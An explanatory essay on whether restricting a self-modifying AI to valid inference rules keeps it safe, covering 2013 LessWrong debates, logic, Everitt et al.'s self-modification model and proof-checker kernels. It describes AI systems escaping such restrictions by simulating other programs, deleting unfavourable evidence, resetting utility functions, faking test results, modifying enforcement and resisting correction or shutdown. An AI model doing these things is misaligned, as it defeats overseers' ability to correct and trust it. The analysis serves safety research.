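# Whether a library of valid reasoning methods can make AI self-modification safe

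## What the proposal is and what "valid" means

Self-modification, in artificial intelligence, is any change a system makes to the program, parameters or stored methods that determine its later behaviour. It matters to AI safety because a system that can improve its own design might keep doing so, each version building the next, until people could no longer follow the changes. A careless change could break the system, and a change that leaves it working well could still remove a safeguard or alter its goals. One response is to use a procedure that accepts or rejects each change. A 2013 proposal takes its criterion from logic and lets the system add a reasoning method to its library only if the method is valid.

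### Where the suggestion comes from

On 10 January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala published *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about AI risk. "SI" was the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers were interested in how an AI could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself.

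A commenter under the post doubted that an AI should be able to modify itself at all, because self-modifying systems are hard to reason about. The commenter argued that a stupid change could easily break the AI and that a malicious AI could wreck its own safety features. An AI that could not rewrite itself would avoid both hazards. It could not repair its own bugs, though it might still report them, and it could become more intelligent only by improving the data it works on. The commenter suggested that those data might include a "database of useful reasoning methods", which would grow while the program stayed fixed.

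The commenter also listed objections, one of which was that such a database might give an AI too little flexibility ever to become superintelligent. The commenter conceded that this might be true. Another was that it might give too much flexibility, because with the right entries the AI could in effect modify itself arbitrarily. To address this second objection, the commenter proposed a filter that accepts "valid" methods and rejects "invalid" ones, and gave an example of each but no definition. A valid method would be to estimate the probability of a statement P and, if it is at least 90%, to estimate the probability of Q given P. An invalid one would be "set the probability of statement P to 0". The description of an AI that may "only make valid modifications to a database of reasoning methods" came from a critic, who was objecting that a powerful AI could simply write and run a different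 program.

A later comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* suggests that software could perhaps filter out every invalid change to an AI's knowledge, as a proof verifier filters out every invalid proof. This comparison is much of the reason to take the suggestion seriously, because logicians have an exact definition of "valid" and can write programs that enforce it. But neither of the commenter's two examples is an inference in the logician's sense, so that definition doesn't cover them.

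A similar design appeared that September in the LessWrong discussion *Why should an AI have to self-modify in order to be super-intelligent?* A decision subroutine picks among options, a thinking subroutine tries to answer questions, and a belief database stores the AI's beliefs. The thinking subroutine may write code and keep it in the database, but the decision subroutine never receives an option that involves changing the AI's code or changing beliefs "in unapproved ways". One participant in that year's debates described approval as a matter of trust. Both a self-modifying AI and a restricted one can invent a new thinking algorithm, but the restricted AI cannot trust it without sufficient justification, while the self-modifying AI can simply decide to. In the database proposal, the justification is that the algorithm is valid. "Rule library" here means the approved set of inference rules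 and reasoning methods that the AI may use and extend.

### Rules, proofs and truth

An inference rule permits a particular kind of conclusion from particular kinds of premises. The best-known rule, modus ponens, permits inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P, where P and Q stand for any statements. A rule is valid if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the letters stand for, so anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion contradicts themselves.

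A truth table shows whether a simple rule is valid. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, counts "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false.

| P | Q | if P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The premises of modus ponens, P and "if P then Q", are both true only in the top row. Q is also true there, so the rule cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Affirming the consequent infers P from "if P then Q" and Q. Its premises are both true in the top row and in the row where P is false and Q is true, but in the latter row the conclusion is false. Suppose a full disk always makes the nightly backup fail, and last night the backup failed. The disk may still be half empty, because an unplugged network cable could also have caused the failure. Mechanics and doctors often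 reason from symptom to cause this way, which is useful for generating hypotheses but does not prove them.

Validity has two limits that matter for an AI. It doesn't guarantee that the premises are true, so modus ponens, though valid, can produce a false conclusion from a false premise. Validity also concerns only truth, not goals, so two systems with opposite goals could use identical rule libraries.

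A proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom (a statement accepted at the outset) or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The axioms and rules together make up a formal system, and a statement is provable, or derivable, if it has a proof. Two properties of such systems carry most of the weight:

- A system is sound if whatever it can prove from some premises is true in every case in which those premises are true.
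- A system is complete if the converse holds, so that whatever is true in every such case also has a proof.

In symbols, write Γ ⊢ φ for "φ has a proof from the premises Γ" and Γ ⊨ φ for "φ is true in every case where all of Γ is true". Soundness is the step from ⊢ to ⊨, and completeness is the step from ⊨ to ⊢. Classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", has both properties. (Philosophers also call a single argument sound when it is valid and has true premises. For a single rule, "valid" and "sound" amount to the same thing.)

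Soundness follows from validity because each line of a proof is either an axiom or derived by a rule from earlier lines. If the axioms are true and every rule is valid, every line is true. Someone who has checked the rules once can therefore accept the conclusion of a ten-million-line proof from a machine they do not understand, as long as every line follows the rules. This makes a rule library appealing for AI safety, because designers can judge a short list of rules instead of the reasoner.

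Gates can also be sound or complete. A sound gate never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and a complete gate never rejects a change that has it. A gate that rejects every change is sound but useless. The commenter was worried about completeness when conceding that a database of reasoning methods might not be flexible enough for superintelligence.

### One invalid rule makes everything provable

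In classical logic, one mistaken entry makes a library of reasoning methods worthless, even if the other thousand are good. Suppthe mistaken entry is affirming the consequent, which infers P from "if P then Q" and Q. If the library already proves some Q, say "0 = 0", then it also proves "if P then Q" for any statement P, say "the next change to my program is safe". Affirming the consequent then lets it prove P, whether or not P is true.

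1. 0 = 0. (Already proved.)
2. If the next change is safe, then 0 = 0. (From line 1. A conditional with a true second half is true, as the table shows.)
3. The next change is safe. (From lines 2 and 1, by affirming the consequent.)

None of the three lines depends on any fact about the change. The same lines with "the next change is not safe" in place of P prove the opposite, and a library that proves every statement and its negation gives no information.

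Switching to a logic that rejects line 2 would not fix the library. Some logicians do object to conditionals like line 2, because arithmetic has nothing to do with the safety of a program, and have built "relevance logics" in which a conditional needs a connection between its halves. But relevance logicians still accept "if the next change is safe and 0 = 0, then 0 = 0". Since 0 = 0 is true, affirming the consequent yields "the next change is safe and 0 = 0", which includes the unwanted conclusion that the next change is safe.

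Adding any invalid rule to classical propositional logic, not just affirming the consequent, makes every statement provable, provided the rule is a general pattern open to all statements. Because the rule is invalid, some assignment of "true" and "false" to its letters makes the premises true and the conclusion false. We can replace each letter marked true with a statement that cannot be false, such as "R or not R", and each letter marked false with one that cannot be true, such as "R and not R". The premises are now true in every case, so by completeness the library can prove them, and the invalid rule then yields the conclusion, C. But C is now false in every case, so the library can also prove "not C". Any statement S then follows, because C implies "C or S", which together with "not C" implies S.

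The proviso about general patterns matters because a narrow invalid rule can produce false beliefs without producing a contradiction. For example, the rule "from any report by sensor 7, infer that the door is shut" will sometimes produce a false belief, but it won't produce a contradiction if nothing else in the library bears on the door. In one respect this is worse for a designer, because a contradiction reveals that the library is flawed as soon as someone finds it, whereas the sensor rule could go unnoticed for years. So designers can't rely on testing a library for contradictions instead of showing that each rule is valid.

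People often affirm the consequent without ending up believing everything, presumably because they rarely follow their own habits of inference to the end and they reject conclusions that look absurd. A program that searches the library for a proof of a statement it needs will follow the rules to the end and accept absurd conclusions, unless somebody builds it to do otherwise. The proof above is three lines long, and a more capable search would probably find it sooner.

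### Reasoning in a system and reasoning about it

The step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 was reasoning in a system, because it applied a rule to get a new line. The argument that every invalid pattern ruins propositional logic was reasoning about a system, because its subject was rules and proofs. The two are easy to confuse. "The disk is full" is a statement about a disk, while "the library proves that the disk is full" is a statement that a certain list of lines exists. If the library is sound, the second statement guarantees the first, but a reasoner needs grounds for thinking the library is sound to use that guarantee.

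An AI with a fixed library can reason entirely within the system, but an AI that extends its own library must also reason about the rules, because to justify a new rule it has to show that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood.

The same demand arises for an AI that builds successors. An agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry discusses how the original agent can trust later ones to keep goals like its own. For a deterministic logical system in which all the agents share the same axioms, the entry bases this trust on a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true. True conclusions don't guarantee similar goals, so the proof is enough only if the successor also chooses its actions from its conclusions the way the original did.

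Even the part of "valid" that concerns truth is easy to define but hard for a system to certify in its own methods. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that a consistent reasoner cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is trustworthy. It therefore cannot simply approve a successor that reasons the same way. LessWrong calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

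### What "arbitrarily" could mean

The objection that a database of reasoning methods would let an AI modify itself arbitrarily can be read in two ways, one much more damaging to the proposal than the other.

"Arbitrarily" might mean any change to how the system searches for conclusions, such as which rules it tries first, which earlier results it keeps at hand, and how long it spends on a line of thought. A chess program that adjusts the weights it gives to different positions is changing itself in this way, but no adjustment makes an illegal move legal. If every conclusion still needs a proof from valid rules, even a terrible search strategy only wastes time and produces no falsehoods. The designers could allow any change to the search and keep the library sound. This would not let them control the AI's behaviour, because the AI acts on the truths it has found, and the search determines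 which truths it finds.

The word might also mean any change to what counts as a conclusion, such as adding affirming the consequent as a reasoning method, loosening the definition of a proof, or replacing the program that checks proofs. Complete freedom to make such changes immediately destroys the guarantee.

The two examples from the comments on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* fall on opposite sides of this distinction, which may have been the commenter's point. The instruction to estimate Q given P once P has reached 90% determines what the AI works out next, but leaves the answer to its existing estimation procedure. Setting the probability of P to 0 fixes an answer without evidence. Read charitably, then, the proposal is to let the AI change how it searches while keeping its standard for conclusions fixed. A working AI might not keep the two so cleanly separate. A critic in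 the same comments argued that any AI smart enough to be worth worrying about must be able to make arbitrary changes to its own store of knowledge and skills, and that this store would itself be a full programming language.

Three questions remain open at this point:

- Does the restriction suffice? Valid rules protect the truth of conclusions drawn from true premises. An AI also has goals, memory and code that acts on the world, and the rules protect none of these unless the designers extend them that far.
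- Can the library admit probabilistic rules? Validity is a property of steps that cannot fail, yet the commenter's own specimen of a good method has a 90% threshold in it, and an AI limited to certainties could conclude very little about the world.
- Does the restriction hold against a system smarter than the people who designed it? The critic who expected the AI to write itself a replacement thought that relying on safeguards was "inherently risky" in that case. The proposer replied that either the objection was wrong or the proposal amounted to not making the AI that powerful.

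## Deciding which changes the rules must cover

A designer who adopts the 2013 proposal has to decide what counts as a change. The proposal restricts additions to the rule library, but an AI's later behaviour also depends on its beliefs, memories, goals and the devices it can operate. Changes to these could make the AI behave very differently even if its library stayed the same.

### An inventory

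The table lists one harmful change to each part of an AI that looks after a company's backups. None of these changes involves an invalid inference.

| Part | Harmful change |
|---|---|
| Stored methods | The AI discards the valid rules it needs for spotting a failing disk. |
| Beliefs | It writes "every file has a second copy" into its beliefs without inferring it from anything. |
| Memory | It deletes the records of failed restores. |
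| Program code | It edits the code that picks commands, so that the code ignores warnings. |
| Goals | It replaces "keep every file recoverable" with "keep the disks empty". |
| Output channels | It copies a new program to another machine and schedules it to run. |

Deletion is the easiest of these to overlook. In deductive logic, it may reduce what the AI can prove but can't introduce false conclusions, because a proof from fewer premises is also a proof from the original ones. But deletion can distort estimates from evidence. If the AI has logged 20 test restores and 10 of them failed, it will estimate that half of restores fail. If it deletes the 10 failures, the same method gives a failure rate of zero. A commenter on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argued that an AI able to delete things from its memory at will can control its beliefs. The proposer of the database answered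 that the AI probably wouldn't have that ability. But every disk fills up eventually, so the designer needs some rule for deletion. One possible rule would let the AI delete only what it can work out again from what remains. The AI could then discard old theorems but never a raw log, so storage could get expensive.

Output channels matter because an AI can change itself through other machines. Another commenter in the same discussion described a loop in which system A improves system B, B improves system C, and C improves A. No system in the loop modifies itself directly, so a rule that covers only self-modification would miss it. The rules also have to cover programs that the AI writes for other computers.

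The rules must also cover changes to the gate and to whatever determines how the system learns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that current safety work mostly targets an agent's rewards, or constrains its state through monitoring and sandboxing. This leaves the agent free to alter the family of hypotheses it can learn, its update rule, and the layer that accepts or rejects its self-edits. The paper warns that an edit can improve performance now while damaging the conditions for later learning, so that people's corrections have little effect. Such an edit need not involve any false belief, and a library of valid rules would let it through.

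Putting a part out of the AI's reach also prevents the AI from repairing that part's faults. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) analyses a loop in which a program proposes changes to a robot's skill library and a gate accepts or rejects them. Because the gate can accept only what the program proposes, a change can help only if a fix exists in the material the program may edit. If the program may edit code but not the perception model, it can only approximate in code what the perception model fails to capture.

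### Where learning ends and self-modification begins

A commenter on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* doubted that there is a clear border between ordinary learning and self-modification. Without one, the rules can't conveniently be limited to self-modification. For example, may the AI edit source code if it leaves the interpreter (the program that runs the code) unchanged? May it follow spoken instructions, or invent its own?

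The border between code and data is unclear because, as another commenter put it, "data can be interpreted as code". Suppose the backup AI's program reads a stored entry that says "when a disk is more than 90% full, delete the oldest backup". Changing 90 to 10 would make the AI delete backups from nearly empty disks, without any change to the program. Keeping code and data in separate memories would not help, because the program would still follow the entry in the data memory. If the entries can also express conditions and repetition, they amount to a programming language, and the fixed program is its interpreter. Programmers can build such an interpreter by accident. One commenter pointed to attackers who assemble a complete programming language from fragments of ordinary library code.

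Which changes count as self-modification depends on what the designer treats as the program and what as its data. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a function that takes everything an agent has done and observed so far and returns its next action. Self-modification, under the paper's definition, includes replacing that function. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps updating its estimates of how much reward each action leads to in each situation, doesn't count, because a single function from histories to actions describes all of its behaviour, even as the estimates change. On a broader definition that includes changes to stored parameters, Q-learning modifies itself constantly. An observer can't tell from an agent's actions alone whether it rewrites its policy. The paper's appendix shows that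 for every policy that rewrites itself, there is one that never does and takes the same actions in the world with the same probabilities.

The proposer of the database conceded that there was no clear boundary and suggested defining self-modification by its effects. Under this definition, a program is not self-modifying if it can neither make arbitrary changes to its source code nor make its behaviour identical to that of an arbitrary program. The second condition is the useful one because it covers stored entries as well as code. But it is too weak to protect the backups. Changing 90 to 10 loses the company's files, even though it doesn't let the AI behave like an arbitrary program.

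### Writing a different program and running it

The main objection in 2013 was that an AI forbidden to change itself could write a completely different program, run it and turn itself off. The critic thought it might do so merely because the database arrangement was wasting processing power. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would not need control of its hardware, because it could write the new program and commit itself to simulating it. This might be slower but would presumably cause much the same problems.

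Whether simulating a program amounts to becoming it depends on what the AI may do with the result. Let X be a program that the AI has written, and let P be the statement "nobody needs the March backup". A library expressive enough for general computation has rules for deriving each state of a running program from the state before. With these the AI can work through X one step at a time and eventually prove "X outputs P". Every line of the proof is true. But the last line is a fact about X, whereas P is a claim about a backup, and to get from one to the other the AI needs a further rule:

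*From "X outputs P", infer P.*

A rule that lets the AI believe any statement a program outputs is invalid in general, because a program can output "0 = 1", and a library containing the rule could then be used to prove anything. (The reflection rule, which goes from "P is provable" to P, looks similar but raises subtler problems.) The inference may be valid for a particular program. For example, if the AI has proved that a program always multiplies correctly, it can believe the products the program prints. Requiring valid rules therefore prevents a simulated program from determining the AI's beliefs unless the AI can show that the program is reliable.

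Even if an AI uses only valid reasoning rules, a program it simulates can end up controlling its actions. Suppose the AI runs any command it can prove that program X outputs. If it correctly proves that X outputs "delete the March backup", it deletes the backup. The AI has drawn no false conclusion, but X now controls what the machine does. Simulating a program is therefore self-modification if the system may accept the program's output as true or act on it, and only a calculation otherwise.

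If X may decide which questions the AI works on, it can also influence the AI indirectly, by steering it towards true reasons for deleting a backup and away from true reasons for keeping it. A designer who doesn't restrict the search strategy would need to make the AI look for specific harms before each command, whatever the search has found.

A blanket ban on using such outputs would be impractical, because a skill is worthless if the AI can never use its output. One critic argued that human-like learning requires an AI to write code that it later uses for cognitive tasks, but also feared that some program deep in this growing collection of skills might start to act like a nested mind with its own goals. A few outputs are easy to check. If a skill factors 8,051 as 83 times 97, the AI can multiply the two numbers and accept the answer without trusting the skill. A judgement about which of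 two ageing disks to replace first can't be checked this way, so the designer must either require a proof about the skill itself or limit what its output can affect.

### How well the replies hold up

The proposer of the database answered the simulation objection by comparing the AI to a web page. With enough calculations, a web page could simulate an entire browser inside its window. A page that can also start new processes on the computer has too much privilege. If it cannot start them, the simulated browser is only an imitation, and the proposer thought the user would always be able to tell.

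The browser comparison describes the machine correctly but is too optimistic about the person using it. A web page that draws a browser on the screen gains no control over the real one, just as proving "X outputs P" doesn't commit the AI to P. But other commenters on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* replied that web pages already persuade people to run programs for them, and that users fall for much cruder imitations than a simulated browser. The proposer answered that researchers could train themselves to recognise the AI's output or avoid looking at it, and somebody then asked what use a program would be if nobody looked at its output.

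In reply, the proposer distinguished the outputs that the AI controls from the program's other outputs. If a researcher asks for the probability of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, the program should read the answer directly from the AI's stored beliefs, without letting the AI choose what to report. The AI could then mislead the researcher only by sabotaging its own beliefs.

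This is a good idea, but a limited one. It depends on the restriction on deletion, because an AI that can choose which evidence to keep can shape its stored beliefs. It also requires beliefs that somebody can query. A database of sentences can be queried directly, but a neural network stores numerical weights, and researchers would have to infer its beliefs from those weights and the activity they produce. Even a perfect reading would show only what the AI believes about the March backup, and what it will do with the backup also depends on its goals.

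Another commenter suggested storing the goals in read-only hardware. The AI could still emulate a version of itself with different goals, but it would judge the emulation's suggestions by its original goals, much as a person can imagine how a sociopath thinks without becoming one. Emulation could therefore let the AI evade limits on its thinking but not on its actions. Read-only storage would also protect the goals from bugs in other modifications.

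Of the replies, this one deals most directly with the danger that a simulated program will choose the AI's actions. But it needs more than read-only memory:

- The code that picks commands has to keep consulting the read-only goals. If the AI can edit that code, it can direct it to a different file.
- The words in the goals have to keep their meaning. If the goal is "keep every file recoverable" and an editable entry defines "recoverable", a change to the entry changes the goal in practice, although every protected bit stays the same.

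Freezing the definitions as well would prevent the AI from improving its concepts, which is a large part of learning. Freezing the goals also preserves any mistakes in them. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a strongly autonomous system must be able to restructure its goals, for instance to adapt to new social norms. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes a compromise in which "metagoals" guide how a system changes its own goals. Some metagoals steer the system towards keeping its goals almost static, and others let the goals change at a measured pace. Even at that pace, many small changes could eventually make the goals very different from the ones the designers chose.

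A small experiment fits the suspicion that values a system can edit will drift towards whatever its task rewards. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different values, such as openness or conservation. In one variant, the agents could revise those values at every iteration, while a set of invariants stayed fixed. The six average final scores spanned a range three times as wide with fixed values as with editable ones. In a preliminary reading, the revised values had become longer and more specific to the task. However, there were only ten runs per variant, and the scores measured performance on a coding benchmark, not safety.

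### Valid rules leave the goals open

Even if the AI's library and beliefs were perfect, its actions would still depend on its goals. Two AIs could have the same rules and the same beliefs about the company's disks, including the true belief that wiping disk 3 would destroy the only copy of the payroll records. If one had the goal of keeping the records and the other had the goal of getting rid of them, the first would leave the disk alone and the second would wipe it, and neither would have made a mistake in reasoning.

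The point holds for any goal that we can write as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Let u be a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and suppose an AI picks whichever action has the highest expected utility, written E[u]. A second AI uses 1 − u instead. For every action,

E[1 − u] = 1 − E[u],

so the action that the first AI ranks highest is the one the second ranks lowest, although they agree on the probability of every outcome.

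Teaching the AI what its designers wanted doesn't by itself change its motives. A commenter on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* compared learning one's intended purpose to learning the mass of the Moon, since in both cases the AI has only gained a fact.

Valid reasoning can lead from a harmless goal to a dangerous plan. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI agents can be expected to develop a goal of self-preservation because it helps with almost any other goal. The backup AI could validly infer that it will make no more backups if somebody switches it off. There is no reason for a rule library to block this inference, since its conclusion is true. Whether the AI then resists being switched off depends on how it chooses actions.

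### Which agents keep their goals

If inference rules don't keep an agent's goals in place, something else in the design has to. Everitt and colleagues rely on how the agent evaluates its future. At each step in their model, the agent takes an action in the world and picks the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any such change at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do, so that a guarantee for the model also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves. The value of a future is the sum of its utilities at each step, with later steps multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

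Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. Whether it types the command depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future and which policy it expects to determine its moves.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9, so that a steady utility of c per step is worth c/(1 − γ) = 10c in total. Suppose also that the agent now averages 0.5 per step, but after the reset would average 0.1 by the original measure, because it would have no reason left to play well.

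| Agent | Utility function applied to the future | Policy expected in the future | Value without reset | Value with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent resets its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that a constant utility of 1 is always an optimal choice for such an agent, because no future can score higher. After the reset, it has no reason to play chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep collecting its meaningless score. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing as it does now whatever it changes, so it is indifferent to the change. It may never use the command, or it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent expects that its successor would play badly after a reset and counts that as a loss,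 so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no optimal policy of a realistic agent makes a harmful change. Suppose the initial policy is optimal by the original utility function, and some successor would act worse after a possible observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so choosing that successor would lower the expected total utility, and an optimal policy won't choose it. Any successor it does choose must also act optimally, so the same argument applies to that successor's choice, and so on indefinitely. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. That is true even of ignorant agents, since an agent that is indifferent to modifying itself may happen not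 to do it.

In this model, an agent therefore preserves its goals only if it predicts what a modification will do and judges the result by its current utility function. A library of valid rules can help only with the prediction. The hedonistic agent resets itself even if it knows that it will play terrible chess afterward. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could also model self-modification correctly and still evaluate its options by the ignorant agent's formula, so the ignorant agent's failure need not come from a mistaken belief. A designer would have to protect the formula an agent uses to evaluate its options as carefully as its goals.

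The theorem also rests on assumptions that a real system would struggle to meet: the agent starts out optimal, it knows which of its actions modify it and how, and its modifications don't affect the probabilities of its observations. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might behave badly in others. It doesn't cover changes that people or other programs make to the agent, or tampering with the evidence. For example, a realistic chess agent will not reset its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

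Where the assumptions do hold, the agent keeps its original utility function even if the designers got it wrong. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist the designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they want, the agent will prefer to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the worry to the people enforcing the restriction. If their enforcement blocks an agent's goal, the agent has an incentive to modify the enforcement.

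One response is to change the agent's goal so that the agent accepts correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from a "basic" goal, one that places no value on its own survival, and constructs a version under which the agent accepts updates. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with the new goal can act just as well by the standards of the old one. A designer working on the database proposal would therefore write the permission to correct the AI into its goal, because no inference rule will supply it.

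## Enforcing the rules with a small proof checker

Inference rules can't supply an AI's goals, but programmers have known since the 1970s how to make a program follow a library of valid rules. They use a proof assistant, which helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. A small trusted program called the kernel does the checking, and only the kernel can mark a statement as proved. Mistakes in the rest of the proof assistant, including the code that searches for proofs, therefore can't turn a false statement into a theorem.

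### A data type that only the rules can produce

The design goes back to Robin Milner, a British computer scientist whose early prover kept running out of memory because it stored every proof. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) explains how he solved this with abstract types. An abstract type hides how a program stores some data and lets other code reach the data only through a fixed set of functions. For example, code that uses a dictionary may insert, update and delete entries but can't directly access the memory where they are stored.

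Milner's 1970s prover, Edinburgh LCF, had an abstract type called "thm", for theorem, whose functions were the inference rules of its logic. Because other code could create a new theorem only by applying these rules to theorems it already had, Milner no longer needed to keep the proofs. *50 years of proof assistants* quotes the original promise that, whatever complicated procedures a user defines, "all values of type thm must be theorems". *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, notes that the soundness of the prover's inferences now depends on the programming language's type system. The designers still have to choose valid rules.

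A toy kernel with three rules shows how this works. Each theorem has the form Γ ⊢ C, where Γ lists the assumptions and C is the conclusion.

```
assume(P)         gives   P ⊢ P

detach(s, t)      takes   s = (Γ ⊢ if P then Q)  and  t = (Δ ⊢ P)
                  gives   Γ, Δ ⊢ Q
                  stops with an error if the two P's differ

discharge(P, t)   takes   t = (Γ ⊢ Q)
                  gives   Γ without P ⊢ if P then Q
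```

The detach rule is modus ponens. Let D be "the disk is full" and B "the backup fails". A search program might make these calls:

1. assume(if D then B) gives "if D then B ⊢ if D then B".
2. assume(D) gives "D ⊢ D".
3. detach(1, 2) gives "if D then B, D ⊢ B".
4. assume(B) gives "B ⊢ B".
5. detach(1, 4) stops with an error.

The last call attempts to affirm the consequent. The kernel compares B, the conclusion of line 4, with D, the first half of the conditional in line 1. They differ, so it returns no theorem. A search program that skips the rules and writes "⊢ D" directly into a thm value won't compile, because code outside the kernel can't access the stored form of a theorem.

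The search program can assume anything, including D itself, but each assumption stays on the list to the left of ⊢. The discharge rule removes an assumption only by moving it into the conclusion. Applying it twice turns line 3 into "⊢ if D, then if (if D then B), then B", which is true whatever the state of the disk. A gate that accepts only theorems with an empty list will therefore never accept D just because the program assumed it.

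Working forward from assumptions is a slow way to find a proof, so people usually start from the goal and break it into easier goals. In LCF, a program called a tactic does this. It takes a goal and returns subgoals that should be enough to prove it, along with a function that assembles the theorem once the subgoals are proved. Tactics lie outside the kernel, so a tactic may be wrong. According to *Computational Logic* (2017), the worst outcome is a disappointed user who proves the subgoals but never gets the theorem. Programmers also have to code every rule twice, once in the kernel and once as a tactic that applies it backwards.

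### Storing the proof and checking it elsewhere

Milner's barrier works only against code that follows the programming language's rules. Code that can write directly to the computer's memory could forge a theorem. Lean, the proof assistant behind many of the AI-written proofs of 2026, has had this problem. According to the July release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could exploit a kernel bug only from inside the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted.

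A designer who doesn't trust an AI's search code would therefore do better to have the AI write out its proof as data for a separate program to check. Lean and Coq, another widely used prover, suit this arrangement because they keep proofs as objects. Storing these objects takes up the space that Milner wanted to save, but anyone can recheck them later, on another machine and with a checker written by someone else. The proof can also come from any prover. In *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in algebra, mathematicians ran automated provers unrelated to Lean, extracted certificates from their output, and turned the certificates into Lean proofs. If an outside prover produced an invalid proof, Lean rejected the translation.

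George Necula applied the same idea to programs in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. It lets someone safely run a stranger's program without relying on the stranger's honesty or skill. The recipient, called the consumer, writes a safety policy that states what the code may do. The stranger, called the producer, writes the program and attaches a certificate. The consumer then runs two short programs of their own. The first reads the code and computes a verification condition, a statement that, if true, guarantees that the code follows the policy. The second checks that the certificate contains a proof of that statement.

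For example, suppose the policy lets a backup program write only to blocks 0 to n − 1 of a disk, and the program is this loop:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    write block i
    i = i + 1
```

The producer supplies an invariant, a property that holds every time the loop comes round. Here i ≥ 0 is enough. The verification condition then has three parts:

- 0 ≥ 0, so the invariant holds at the start.
- If i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1, so the policy allows the write.
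- If i ≥ 0 and i < n, then i + 1 ≥ 0, so the invariant still holds next time.

The certificate proves these three lines for disks of every size, without any test runs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the same pattern as the usual form of a safety proof, in which a property holds initially, every step preserves it, and it rules out a violation. If somebody changes "i < n" to "i ≤ n" after the producer has signed off, the second line becomes false at i = n, so the old certificate no longer fits the code and nobody can write a new one.

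In a self-modifying AI, the designers would be the consumer, the AI would be the producer, and the two short programs would be the gate. The AI would do the hard part, finding the invariant and the proof.

### What the AI may rewrite

With a kernel in place, the AI can replace its tactics, retrain the component that guesses the next step, or choose steps at random without proving a false theorem, unless the kernel or the axioms are faulty. If modifying itself "arbitrarily" means only that the AI changes how it searches for proofs, the design meets the 2013 proposal's requirement.

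Current AI provers already work this way. CoCo-Prover, the system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), proves theorems about programs by inventing smaller lemmas and planning how to prove them. The plans only guide the search. A lemma counts as proved only when Lean has accepted its proof and the proof of every generated lemma it depends on. The paper shows that the final theorem then follows from the starting library, as long as the proof contains no placeholders or unapproved axioms. The argument orders the lemmas so that each comes after the ones it uses. The first needs only the starting library, the second needs only the library and the first, and so on up to the theorem.

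A kernel doesn't guarantee that the search will ever finish, and it still leaves open which truths the AI looks for.

### Bugs in the kernel

The most direct way to keep a kernel free of bugs is to make it short enough for people to read. HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, has ten inference rules and three axioms, and its kernel is a few hundred lines of code. Paulson and colleagues put the whole distribution at 84 MB in 2019, most of it libraries of proofs. Lean's kernel handles a richer logic and is thousands of lines long.

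Even short kernels have had bugs. HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar, four of the best-known provers, have all had versions that could prove false statements. Such a soundness bug ruins a prover just as one invalid rule ruins a library. In December 2025, *The Equational Theories Project* described such bugs as rare. A cluster of them turned up in Lean the following summer.

The best-documented case concerns the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that you can start from any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traced the error to the kernel's handling of certain data types that refer to themselves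 from inside another type. The kernel dropped some unused parameters before checking them, so it could miss an ill-formed expression in them. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but the proof bypassed it and went directly to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example.

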